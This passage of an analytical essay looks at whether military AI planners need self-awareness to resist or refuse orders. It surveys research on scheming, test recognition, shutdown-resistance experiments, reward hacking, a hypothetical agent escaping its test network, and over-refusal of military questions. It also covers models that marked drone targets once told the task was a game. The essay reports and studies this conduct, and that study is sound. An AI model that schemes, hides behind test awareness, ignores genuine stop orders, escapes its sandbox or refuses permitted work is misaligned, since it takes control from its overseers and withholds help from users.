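### What deliberate resistance requires

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out this argument in detail. Carlsmith defines "scheming" as performing well in training to gain power later, either for the AI itself or for other AIs. A schemer needs situational awareness, which for Carlsmith includes knowing that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It also needs a goal that extends beyond "the episode", the period over which training rewards or penalises the results of its actions. Finally, it must conclude that scoring well now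 will help it gain the power to pursue that goal.

Suppose training has accidentally given the bridge planner the goal of destroying as many bridges as possible, although its developers wanted it to destroy only those an officer selects. To protect its goal on purpose, the planner would have to represent three things.

| What the planner must represent | Example | Kind of self-awareness |
|---|---|---|
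| People can alter it | Developers retrain planners whose plans they dislike | Situational awareness |
| The alteration would defeat its goal | After retraining, it would spare bridges it now aims to destroy | A self-model that covers its goal and future behaviour |
| Its conduct affects whether they alter it | If it spares those bridges in tests, the developers will leave it alone | Situational awareness, including evaluation awareness, and a self-model |

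The planner doesn't need experiences to do any of this. It doesn't need introspection either, because it could infer its goal from a record of its own plans, as an outsider could. Metacognition would help it judge whether it could keep up the pretence, but it could still try without metacognition, though it might fail.

Carlsmith separates general knowledge of how machine learning works from "self-locating" information, such as which company is training the model and when. He notes that a model could start scheming with very little self-locating information if it reasoned that a high score would probably help it whoever and wherever it was. Hiding a planning system's name and maker from it would therefore be weak protection.

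Knowledge alone doesn't produce resistance, though. A planner could know how its developers retrain it and still aim only to carry out the officer's current order. Carlsmith's gut estimate is a chance of about 25% that a model will scheme if it is goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat more capable than humans and trained with methods like those of 2023. Because the estimate assumes situational awareness, it doesn't measure how much awareness adds to the risk.

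Carlsmith gives several reasons why scheming might not benefit a model. Training keeps adjusting the model while it schemes, and may change the goal the scheming was meant to protect. Planning for the distant future also takes effort away from the task, which might lower the model's score. And until a model is situationally aware, training penalises any long-term goal that reduces its immediate reward. Developers who could detect when that awareness arises would know how long they had to shape the model's goals before it could start scheming.

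### Recognising a test

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how often models suspect they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often openly declined the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

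To make the tests realistic, the researchers copied the tools and message formats of a real coding assistant. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in this environment, most models did no better than chance at telling the results from records of real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real use, so the tasks themselves made the tests recognizable.

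A military test could have the same problem. A planner that has never been ordered to attack a capital city might take such an order for an exercise, however realistic the map. If a real order would raise the same suspicion, the test is still a fair guide to what the planner would do in war, as Souly and colleagues point out for their own scenarios. But then the planner might treat a real war as an exercise, which is also dangerous.

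Models detect tests more often than their replies show. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern in the activations of each of six open models that separated test questions from ordinary users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's replies showed signs of suspecting a test, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which ones. Test questions also differ from ordinary messages in style, so the pattern may partly reflect style. It is still connected to what models write about tests, because strengthening its test-like side made three of the four models they tried mention being tested more often.

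Developers probably can't count on this ability going away. Heidari and colleagues found the pattern in two Olmo models straight after pretraining, and post-training made it clearer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability grows steadily with model size across four model families.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. When the researchers added or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises that result and also cites a 2026 study of open models, in which the same kind of intervention had at most small effects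 on the models' answers. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios when Anthropic tried suppressing such thoughts. Test results can therefore make at least some models look better behaved than they are, but nobody has established by how much.

A system can also behave differently in tests without any self-awareness. An image classifier might do well on a test range because its training photographs came from there, then fail in a muddy field. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this fragility and contrasts it with a strategic system that pursues different objectives in tests and in deployment. The test alone cannot distinguish the two. More varied training might fix the fragile classifier, but it could give a strategic system more practice at recognising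 tests.

Evaluation awareness also makes a system harder to supervise even when it does nothing wrong. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Even with no evidence of disobedience, a commander in that position would lack good evidence that the system was obedient.

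### Being told to stop

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

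These models had a task but no instruction on whether the task or the shutdown took priority. When Palisade told them in advance to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the results. When they told three models that shutdown took priority and that the way to comply was to make the next request as usual, the models stopped resisting. The models still did not resist when the instructions added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. In the original version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning had sometimes included speculation that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle.

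This is a good explanation of these particular tests, though one of Palisade's results fits it less well. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, notes that models resisted more when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. If models resisted because they were unsure which order had authority, that move should have reduced their resistance.

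The models needed little self-knowledge to resist shutdown. They needed only a self-model small enough to represent that the next request would end their work, and a tendency to finish tasks could explain the rest of their behavior. If a military planner ignores a stop order and completes a strike on a bridge, the bridge is destroyed whatever the cause. But the cause affects the remedy, because clearer orders are more likely to work on a planner that misjudges which instruction takes priority than on one that is protecting itself.

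A larger study, *ShutdownMod* (2026), removed some of the ambiguity. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted stop orders into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that an order came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

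The researchers also ran a version with no signature to check. In a third version, they hid a false stop order in the data the agent was reading, as an enemy might. All the figures below come from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
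| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop orders carried no signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all of those from its operator but also most of the false ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false orders and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. An enemy can stop a weapon that obeys every stop order, so some resistance to such orders is desirable if the system can't check who sent them.

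On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason models gave for continuing was that the order looked suspicious. Others put the task first or said they had nearly finished. After a warning that its budget was running out, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix". A wish to survive was not a common reason, but on one set of tasks about half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. Verification didn't always help. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the software had confirmed that the order was genuine.

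In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model kept working without openly refusing, so an operator watching only for refusals would have missed them. The remedy doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. *The Law of Stop* observes that a model's output does nothing until other software executes it. A weapon's designers can put the stop in that software, so that it works even if the model doesn't comply. For a drone that has lost contact with its operators, this is possible only if a time limit or a boundary was built in before it left.

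### Losing control without much self-knowledge

Machines have behaved in ways their designers did not intend without any of the knowledge in Carlsmith's argument. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. In a case OpenAI described in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly without finishing the race. The agent did not need to know that it was a program or that anyone might retrain it, because trial and error had favoured the actions that scored well.

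Reasoning models also game their instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that the models it studied almost never mentioned being tested when they did this, though it cautions that models may recognise a test without saying so.

Tucker Hamilton's imaginary drone attacked the tower relaying its operator's "no-go" orders so that it could go on scoring. It resembles the boat in the boat race more than Carlsmith's schemer. The drone might have hit the tower by chance in simulated missions, scored more afterwards and learned to repeat the attack. This requires no self-model, and engineers would probably see the attacks in the simulator. Alternatively, a drone that had never attacked a tower might work out from its knowledge of the mission that destroying one would stop the orders. That requires it to represent how orders affect its own behaviour, and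 the first attack could happen in the field.

The scoring makes the failure possible in both versions of this story, while self-knowledge makes it harder to foresee. If the drone also scored points for obeying a no-go order, it would gain much less by attacking the tower.

Self-knowledge could play a larger part in other failures. Suppose an AI agent is taking a test of its hacking ability on an isolated network, and it breaks out and attacks another company's systems to find out how the test is scored.

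This agent has to represent that something is scoring it, a form of evaluation awareness, but it doesn't have to fear shutdown or retraining, or have any goal that outlasts the test. An agent that didn't know it was in a test would have less reason to look for the scorer. But the isolation would be just as weak against an agent that left the test environment for some other reason. Stronger isolation would help against both kinds of agent, while removing evaluation awareness would help only against the one looking for the scorer.

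### Doubt that makes correction easier

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a theorem that makes resistance to shutdown look hard to avoid. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or stop anyone from pressing it. Under some innocuous-looking assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise, and will press the button itself if it prefers what follows a press. Most systems with a task can expect to get more of it done while they are running, which gives them a reason to prefer that the button stay unpressed.

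Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad asks. When an officer calls off a strike, an AI planner that pursues the officer's aims also has reason to treat the order as evidence that something is wrong with the strike.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The human knows what is best but may make mistakes.

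Suppose the planner estimates that a strike is worth +10 to its commander with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, perhaps because it is uncertain how much the commander cares about keeping the bridge for later. Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A perfect overseer would approve the strike when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the overseer makes the wrong choice at a rate e, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e, which is less than the value of acting alone when e is above one-third.

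The planner's willingness to defer depends heavily on how sure it is about the strike.

| Planner's probability that the strike is good | Best result without deferring | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (it switches itself off) | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A planner that is certain has nothing to learn from the overseer, so it expects to lose by deferring whenever the overseer might be wrong. Overconfidence can have the same effect. Suppose a good strike is worth 10, a bad one −20 and no strike 0. The planner assigns a 95% probability to the strike being good when the true figure is 80%, and the overseer errs 20% of the time. The planner calculates that acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting alone is worth only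 4 on average to its commander, while deferring would have been worth 5.6.

The self-knowledge that helps here is metacognition about goals, an accurate sense of how badly the planner may have misunderstood what its commander wants. Calibrated confidence about which bridge is in the picture isn't enough, because a planner can identify the bridge correctly and still be wrong about whether the commander wants it destroyed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

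Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A machine also shouldn't defer to just anyone. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

In war, an enemy who can forge orders in effect raises the overseer's error rate. If more than a third of the decisions that reach the planner are wrong, an 80%-confident planner does better to ignore them all, including the genuine ones. Signatures help by letting the planner identify and discard forged orders. This may partly explain why most models in the experiments by Biyani and colleagues obeyed more often when they could check who had sent an order.

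The game makes some generous assumptions. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. A planner that had accidentally acquired the goal of destroying bridges would gain nothing by deferring, however accurate its doubts. The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that could learn about the human's wishes in other ways might do better by disabling the switch first and deciding what to do afterwards.

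### Building systems that know less about themselves

Another approach is to remove the knowledge and goals that deliberate resistance depends on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with explicit probabilities. Its designers would give it no lasting goals and no built-in situational awareness. It could also estimate the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

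Such a system would lack the motive for scheming and much of the knowledge it requires. It could still help a commander with strategy. For example, if asked how often an attack from the north would succeed, it could account for what the defender has learned from the attacker's past raids. It would treat the attacker's habits as ordinary data and wouldn't have to identify the attacker as itself.

The commander would mainly lose the system's ability to act independently. A system that only answers questions can't fly a drone after jamming cuts the link to its operators, which is when armed forces most want autonomy. They could write a program that repeatedly queries the Scientist AI for the action that would best achieve the mission and then carries out that action. The combined system would have a goal even if the Scientist AI did not, so the commander would again have to worry about controlling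 it.

Developers may also struggle to keep a capable system unaware of its situation. Carlsmith thinks they should explore ways to avoid situational awareness, which coding and some safety research might not need. But he warns that the more sophisticated a model is, the more easily it can infer what its developers try to hide. He also gives the example of a robot butler, which would have to understand its own abilities to judge which jobs it could do. A military planning system needs similar knowledge, such as how long its drones can fly and how often it misidentifies targets, but it doesn't need to know how its developers decide whether to retrain it.

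Designers of a narrow system can withhold information about its training and testing, as they did with Pluribus and DeepNash. That is much harder with a language model trained on internet text about machine learning. A planner that couldn't tell an exercise from a war would also need another safeguard, such as a physical lock on its weapons, to keep it from firing live missiles in an exercise.

Developers could instead leave the self-knowledge in place and change what the system prefers. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in small grid puzzles to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Such an agent collects as many coins as it can in the time it has, but it has no reason to resist a shutdown to get more time. Thorstad objects that this indifference can make the agent miss large gains. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses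 a button that adds three more. The agent presses it only about half the time, even if the extra moves would bring in far more coins. A patrol drone with the same training would be easy to recall, but it might also fly home when another hour in the air would have found the enemy.

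## Does refusing an order require self-awareness?

Some people believe that only a self-aware machine could refuse an order, because to refuse is to reject an act as one's own. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd understands that he has received an order and that he would be the one doing the killing. If his rifle jams instead, the order also goes unfulfilled, but nobody would say that the rifle refused. On this view, a machine with no idea of itself as an agent can fail to carry out an order, as the rifle does, but it can't refuse one.

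### Conscience and blocking

This argument works for conscientious refusal, which depends on seeing the act as one's own. The soldier objects to his part in the killing, and he might put down his rifle even if he knew that someone else would fire. To refuse in this way, a machine would need a self-model that includes its role in what happens. Even if conscience requires guilt, and therefore phenomenal consciousness, an officer would receive the same refusal whether or not the machine felt anything.

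A machine can also decline an order by checking it against a rule and reporting that the rule forbids it. This is blocking, which the comparison between the soldier and the rifle leaves out. Blocking doesn't require the machine to have a view about whose act it would be. If an officer orders a bridge destroyed, blocking has the same immediate effect as conscientious refusal.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) come close to saying that refusal requires awareness. They distinguish deliberate non-compliance from malfunction, and they require a machine to be "aware" (their quotation marks) that someone is asking it to do something, instead of reacting directly to the input. The machine therefore has to assess a command before acting on it, but it doesn't have to think of itself as an agent. One of their proposed designs refuses every request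 in a fixed set, such as all requests from a person named Michael, and to do that the machine would only have to read the name.

A single refusal rarely shows whether self-awareness was involved. One of their examples of conscientious objection is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so would be immoral. An ordinary email filter could block the same messages without being self-aware.

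### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots, which they had built in a simulator. The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out.

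When the software proposes a strike, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then checks these statements against two sets of constraints. The first contains prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the governor stops the strike if it would violate any of them. The second contains obligations from the mission's rules of engagement, at least one of which must require lethal force. If the strike passes both checks, the governor searches for the weapon and release position that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage. It stops the strike if every option would cause too much collateral damage relative to the target's military importance.

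Suppose an officer orders a strike on a bridge that stands next to a medieval chapel. The prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the system has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Both conditions are met, so the governor suppresses the strike, the robot resumes its mission, and the operator receives a message about the constraint.

The officer has received an open refusal and a reason for it. The governor uses some data about the robot's own state, but its design does not represent the robot as the originator of the strike. The governor could check strikes proposed by a person in the same way. Arkin told Robohub that the logic behind such work "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

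A machine can therefore disobey a commander even if it has no self-knowledge. The governor can also fail to block a strike that it should. If the sensors miss the chapel, the prohibition doesn't apply and the strike goes ahead. Arkin and his colleagues wrote that a major assumption of their research was that machines could identify targets accurately enough.

### A robot at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a robot that uses slightly more self-knowledge to decide whether to refuse an order. It checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, and can do it now. It also checks whether its social role obliges it to obey and whether obeying would break a rule.

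They wrote the last two checks as logic. The robot adopts a goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and has no permission to leave φ undone:

obl(φ) ∧ ¬per(¬φ) ⇒ goal(φ)

A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. If an action might harm any agent, including the robot itself, the robot has permission not to do it.

In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a table to walk forward. It replied that it could not, because there was "no support ahead". When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. Different mechanisms produced the two replies. The first time, the robot accepted the order and started its walking routine, which stopped when the sonar found no surface. The robot stored a record of that failure in its memory. When the second order came, the record triggered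 the safety rule, and the robot rejected the goal without trying to walk. Only the second reply was the kind of refusal that an officer would have to overrule.

The person then promised to catch the robot. The robot said "Okay" and walked forward when told to again. Its safety rule allows exceptions, and it apparently treated the promise as an exception. Briggs and Scheutz don't describe any check on whether the person could or would keep the promise.

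The robot has a thin self-model, which contains the routines it knows, what it can physically do and whom it must obey. The word "self" even appears in the rules, where it marks which robot would fall off the table. But if a programmer replaced "self" with "robot 7" throughout, the robot would behave the same way.

A refusal can also sound much more personal than the process behind it. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark of robot disobedience, includes a scene where a supervisor asks a robot to carry an overloaded crate. The robot can comply, offer to fetch a dolly, or say "I'm worried this is unsafe". One policy in the benchmark chooses how to refuse using a statistical model fitted to people's ratings. A robot using this policy could choose the "worried" answer because people tend to rate it highly.

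### How language models learn to refuse

Language models have no hand-written list of this kind. They learn most of their refusals in post-training, from examples of suitable refusals or from rewards for declining requests that developers consider unsafe. Neither method requires the network to represent itself, because it can learn "I can't help with that" as a sentence that follows certain requests.

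The network then applies what it has learned to requests that resemble the examples. If it has learned to respond to topic or vocabulary, it may refuse to tell an army medic how a nerve agent kills, even though the medic wants to treat casualties.

A soldier's conscience also comes partly from upbringing and training, so the fact that developers trained a system to refuse doesn't show that it is merely blocking requests. That depends on whether it refuses because of the words of the request or because of what it would be helping to do.

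Anthropic tries to train Claude to do more than avoid a list of forbidden topics. Its current constitution for Claude, published on 21 January 2026, moves away from what *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) calls a simple list of rules. Anthropic's post introducing the document, *Claude's new constitution*, describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but adds that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

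Under its constitution, Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines a task, according to a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should make clear that it isn't helping. It should not hand over deliberately poor work while implying it is the best it can do. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* reports that Claude may also refuse harmful requests from Anthropic, its maker.

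If Claude followed this passage reliably, an officer would not face the worst case, covert non-compliance. But the passage is weak evidence that Claude has a conscience, because it describes the conduct Anthropic wants. A model trained on it could learn to talk like a conscientious objector without considering its own part in any action. *Claude's constitution* deliberately uses human terms such as "virtue", because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline production models, so a version of Claude built for a special purpose might follow other principles.

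### Refusal rates on military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models decline military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers put these questions to 31 public models and three military ones. They searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't", and another model classified each reply containing one as a refusal, a deflection or an admission of ignorance.

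Among the public models, outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1%. These rates don't apply to ordinary military use, because the veterans picked questions that would provoke refusals. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that public models refuse too much.

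Some of the non-answers may not have come from the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned blank replies to 12.8% of the questions, and FitzGerald and colleagues attribute these to separate filtering software. Such a filter does much the same job as Arkin's governor.

Letting a model reason before it answers had no consistent effect on refusals. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83.3% of the veterans' questions with reasoning on and 41.6% with it off. On 1,047 questions written by another model, it refused slightly less often with reasoning (75.2%) than without (84.3%). If reasoning led the model to reflect on its own part in warfare, the effect should have been more consistent, although many of the model-written questions were unrealistic.

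*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The models refused only 33 times in about 10,900 answers, even though any reply that didn't select one of the three options counted as a refusal. Most models never refused, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%, for Qwen 3 Next 80B.

The difference between the studies comes largely from the questions. Choosing the correct statement of a rule from three options is very different from explaining a weapon or a terrorist tactic to a soldier. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the questions in ARMOR 2025. DeepSeek R1 refused least often of the public models in the first study and had the second-highest refusal rate in the other. A model's refusal rate on one set of military questions is therefore a poor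 predictor of its rate on another.

Johns and colleagues got few refusals, and found that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to have triggered some of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B both refused questions about when a unit may fire, although the questions stated the rules that applied. The models seem to have reacted to the vocabulary, but Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only three questions in all, and the researchers didn't test whether it would have answered them with the suspect words replaced.

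### Marking targets for drones

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests in which models did tasks closer to combat than answering questions about war. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). In one test, the models marked military targets in drone images of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine. In another, they reported whether people were visible at a series of locations, and after reporting people at a location, they saw the aftermath of a strike there. A third test used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound.

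Refusals were uncommon, and no separate filter blocked a request. Most models kept reporting after seeing casualties. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that an image looked like a scene with casualties, then added "that's fine, just report".

Models that resisted usually complied when the researchers told them they were playing a game. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked at least one target in 36% of its responses to plain requests and in 82% when told it was playing a game, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 6% to 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*.

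This collapse doesn't prove that the original refusals were unreflective. A person who thought the soldiers were video game characters might mark them too. The models' responses to plain requests are better evidence. Vals notes that models typically refuse to make the decision to strike, yet most of them supplied the information a weapon would use to make it. A system that objected to its part in killing would have reason to refuse both. The models' refusals seem to depend more on the form of the request than on how the answer would be used.

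The tests were limited to commercial models outside any real military system, and they did not measure how accurately the models found targets. A model also has to recognise civilians before it can refuse an order on their behalf. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in Minab as a target in 22 of 32 trials. It had mistaken the school for part of the compound, so it had little reason to refuse.

### Skill without refusal

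Better strategists do not seem to refuse more, and removing refusal does not seem to damage their strategy, which suggests that refusal does not come with the ability to outthink an opponent. GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in GENSTRAT's unfamiliar card games, but it went from marking almost no drone targets to marking them nearly every time because of a claim about a game. GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the veterans' questions, but it launched a campaign of nuclear strikes in Payne's simulated crises.

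Military knowledge doesn't cause refusal or remove it either. EdgeRunner AI took an open model that refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions and trained it on military material, and the resulting model still refused 96.7%. FitzGerald and colleagues later raised that military model's answer rate by 66.5 percentage points, with an average relative loss of about 2% on other military tasks. Those tasks did not include contests against a thinking opponent, so the result shows that refusal can be separated from military knowledge but only suggests that it can be separated from strategic ability.

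Newer models do not consistently refuse more or less often than older ones. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5 marked targets in 6% of its responses to the satellite images and its successor Opus 5.5 in 92%, while the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13% over the same period. The Vals researchers link the change in Claude to the constitution of January 2026, which they say drops an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. That is plausible, but much else will have changed between the two models. Part of the increase could also come from better image recognition, since a model that recognises more objects in a picture has more to mark.

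Most refusals in these studies therefore look like blocking that the models learned in training. None of the researchers looked for conscientious refusal, though, so they could have missed some.

### Signs of reflective refusal

The best candidate so far for a self-aware refusal comes from the Vals test in which reports led to strikes. Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children, and explosives then hit them. The model stopped and wrote that "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people", according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. It gave its own role as the reason for stopping, as a conscientious refuser would.

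But the model had also just seen pictures of casualties, and those alone might have triggered a trained refusal. When the researchers restyled the images in one such sequence to look like a video game, Opus 5.5's refusal rate fell from about 90% to about 20%. Both explanations fit that drop, because the new images were less gruesome and gave the model less reason to think anyone was dying. The model's stated reason doesn't settle which explanation is right, since Lindsey got a Claude model to say it had intended a word that he had inserted himself.

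A better test would keep the content the same and change only the model's role. Researchers could tell a model that two systems, A and B, are examining the same drone images, and that A's reports trigger strikes while B's go into an archive. They would tell the model that it is A in half the trials and B in the other half. The prompts would differ by a single letter, so refusals triggered by vocabulary or gore would be about equally common in both. If the model refused much more often as A, it would have to be using a self-model that included its part in the strikes.

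A programmer could make a robot pass this test by adding one line to Briggs and Scheutz's rules, telling it to refuse if its report would trigger a strike. The researchers would therefore need to test roles that nobody had trained the model for. They might ask it to translate the radio message that guides the drone, or to choose which images the pilot never sees. A reflective refuser should object to these tasks when it understands what they lead to, even if the request contains no violent words. It should also answer harmless questions that happen to use military terms, such as a driver asking when to "engage" the clutch.

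Researchers could then look inside the model for the representation of its role and disrupt it. If the model stopped refusing to guide strikes but still refused to explain how to poison someone, only the first refusal would depend on the self-model.

A model that passed all of these tests would have shown that its refusals depend on what it believes about its own role, but not that it feels guilt. The dependence on belief matters to a commander because beliefs can be false. An enemy could stop the model by convincing it that its reports were leading to civilian deaths, and a commander could keep it working by telling it that the reports went to an archive.

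## Should a military system be able to refuse an order?

A machine needs very little self-knowledge to refuse an order, so armed forces can choose whether to build in that ability. Human soldiers can already refuse orders, and the law sometimes requires them to.

### The duty to disobey

In its teaching material, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tells soldiers that they must refuse an order they believe to be unlawful. It accepts that armed forces depend on obedience but puts loyalty to the state and its laws above loyalty to a commander. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order is guilty of a war crime if he knew the circumstances that made it unlawful, or could reasonably have been expected to know them.

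Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, supports this duty indirectly, by limiting when an order can excuse a crime rather than by requiring anyone to disobey. A person who commits a crime under the Statute while following an order is still responsible unless three conditions all hold: the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

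The word "manifestly" matters because soldiers, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, have to act quickly in combat and can't be expected to draw fine legal distinctions. The American Manual for Courts-Martial therefore excuses a soldier who followed an order, unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. The International Criminal Court has given little further guidance. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the court first dealt with the defence of superior orders in the Al Hassan case, in three pages of an 822-page judgment.

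If an officer orders his troops to shoot prisoners, they can refuse, and a court can punish them if they don't. A weapon that carries out every order removes this check, because nobody else has to agree to the order. The human check often fails, though, as it did in the best-known American case.

### The Thompson drone

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai, where faulty intelligence had placed an enemy unit. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers. At one point he told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the villagers or on him.

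In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) ask whether a drone could do what Thompson did. Their imaginary "Thompson drone" would recognise unarmed civilians and alert the troops by text message or synthetic voice. They considered such a drone impossible in May 2025 but increasingly plausible.

They sort military AI into tools, coaches and enforcers, according to how much discretion the system has over goals and how free people are to ignore it. A tool, such as a missile-defence system, serves a narrow goal that someone has set. A coach can recommend which goals should come first, for example by urging a unit to stop firing and protect civilians, but the soldiers are free to ignore it. An enforcer, such as a drone that threatens to shoot the soldiers, takes away that freedom. A drone that reports the unit to a higher headquarters falls between a coach and an enforcer. It leaves the soldiers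 less free than one that only advises them, much as a sports coach has more power if he can take a player off the field.

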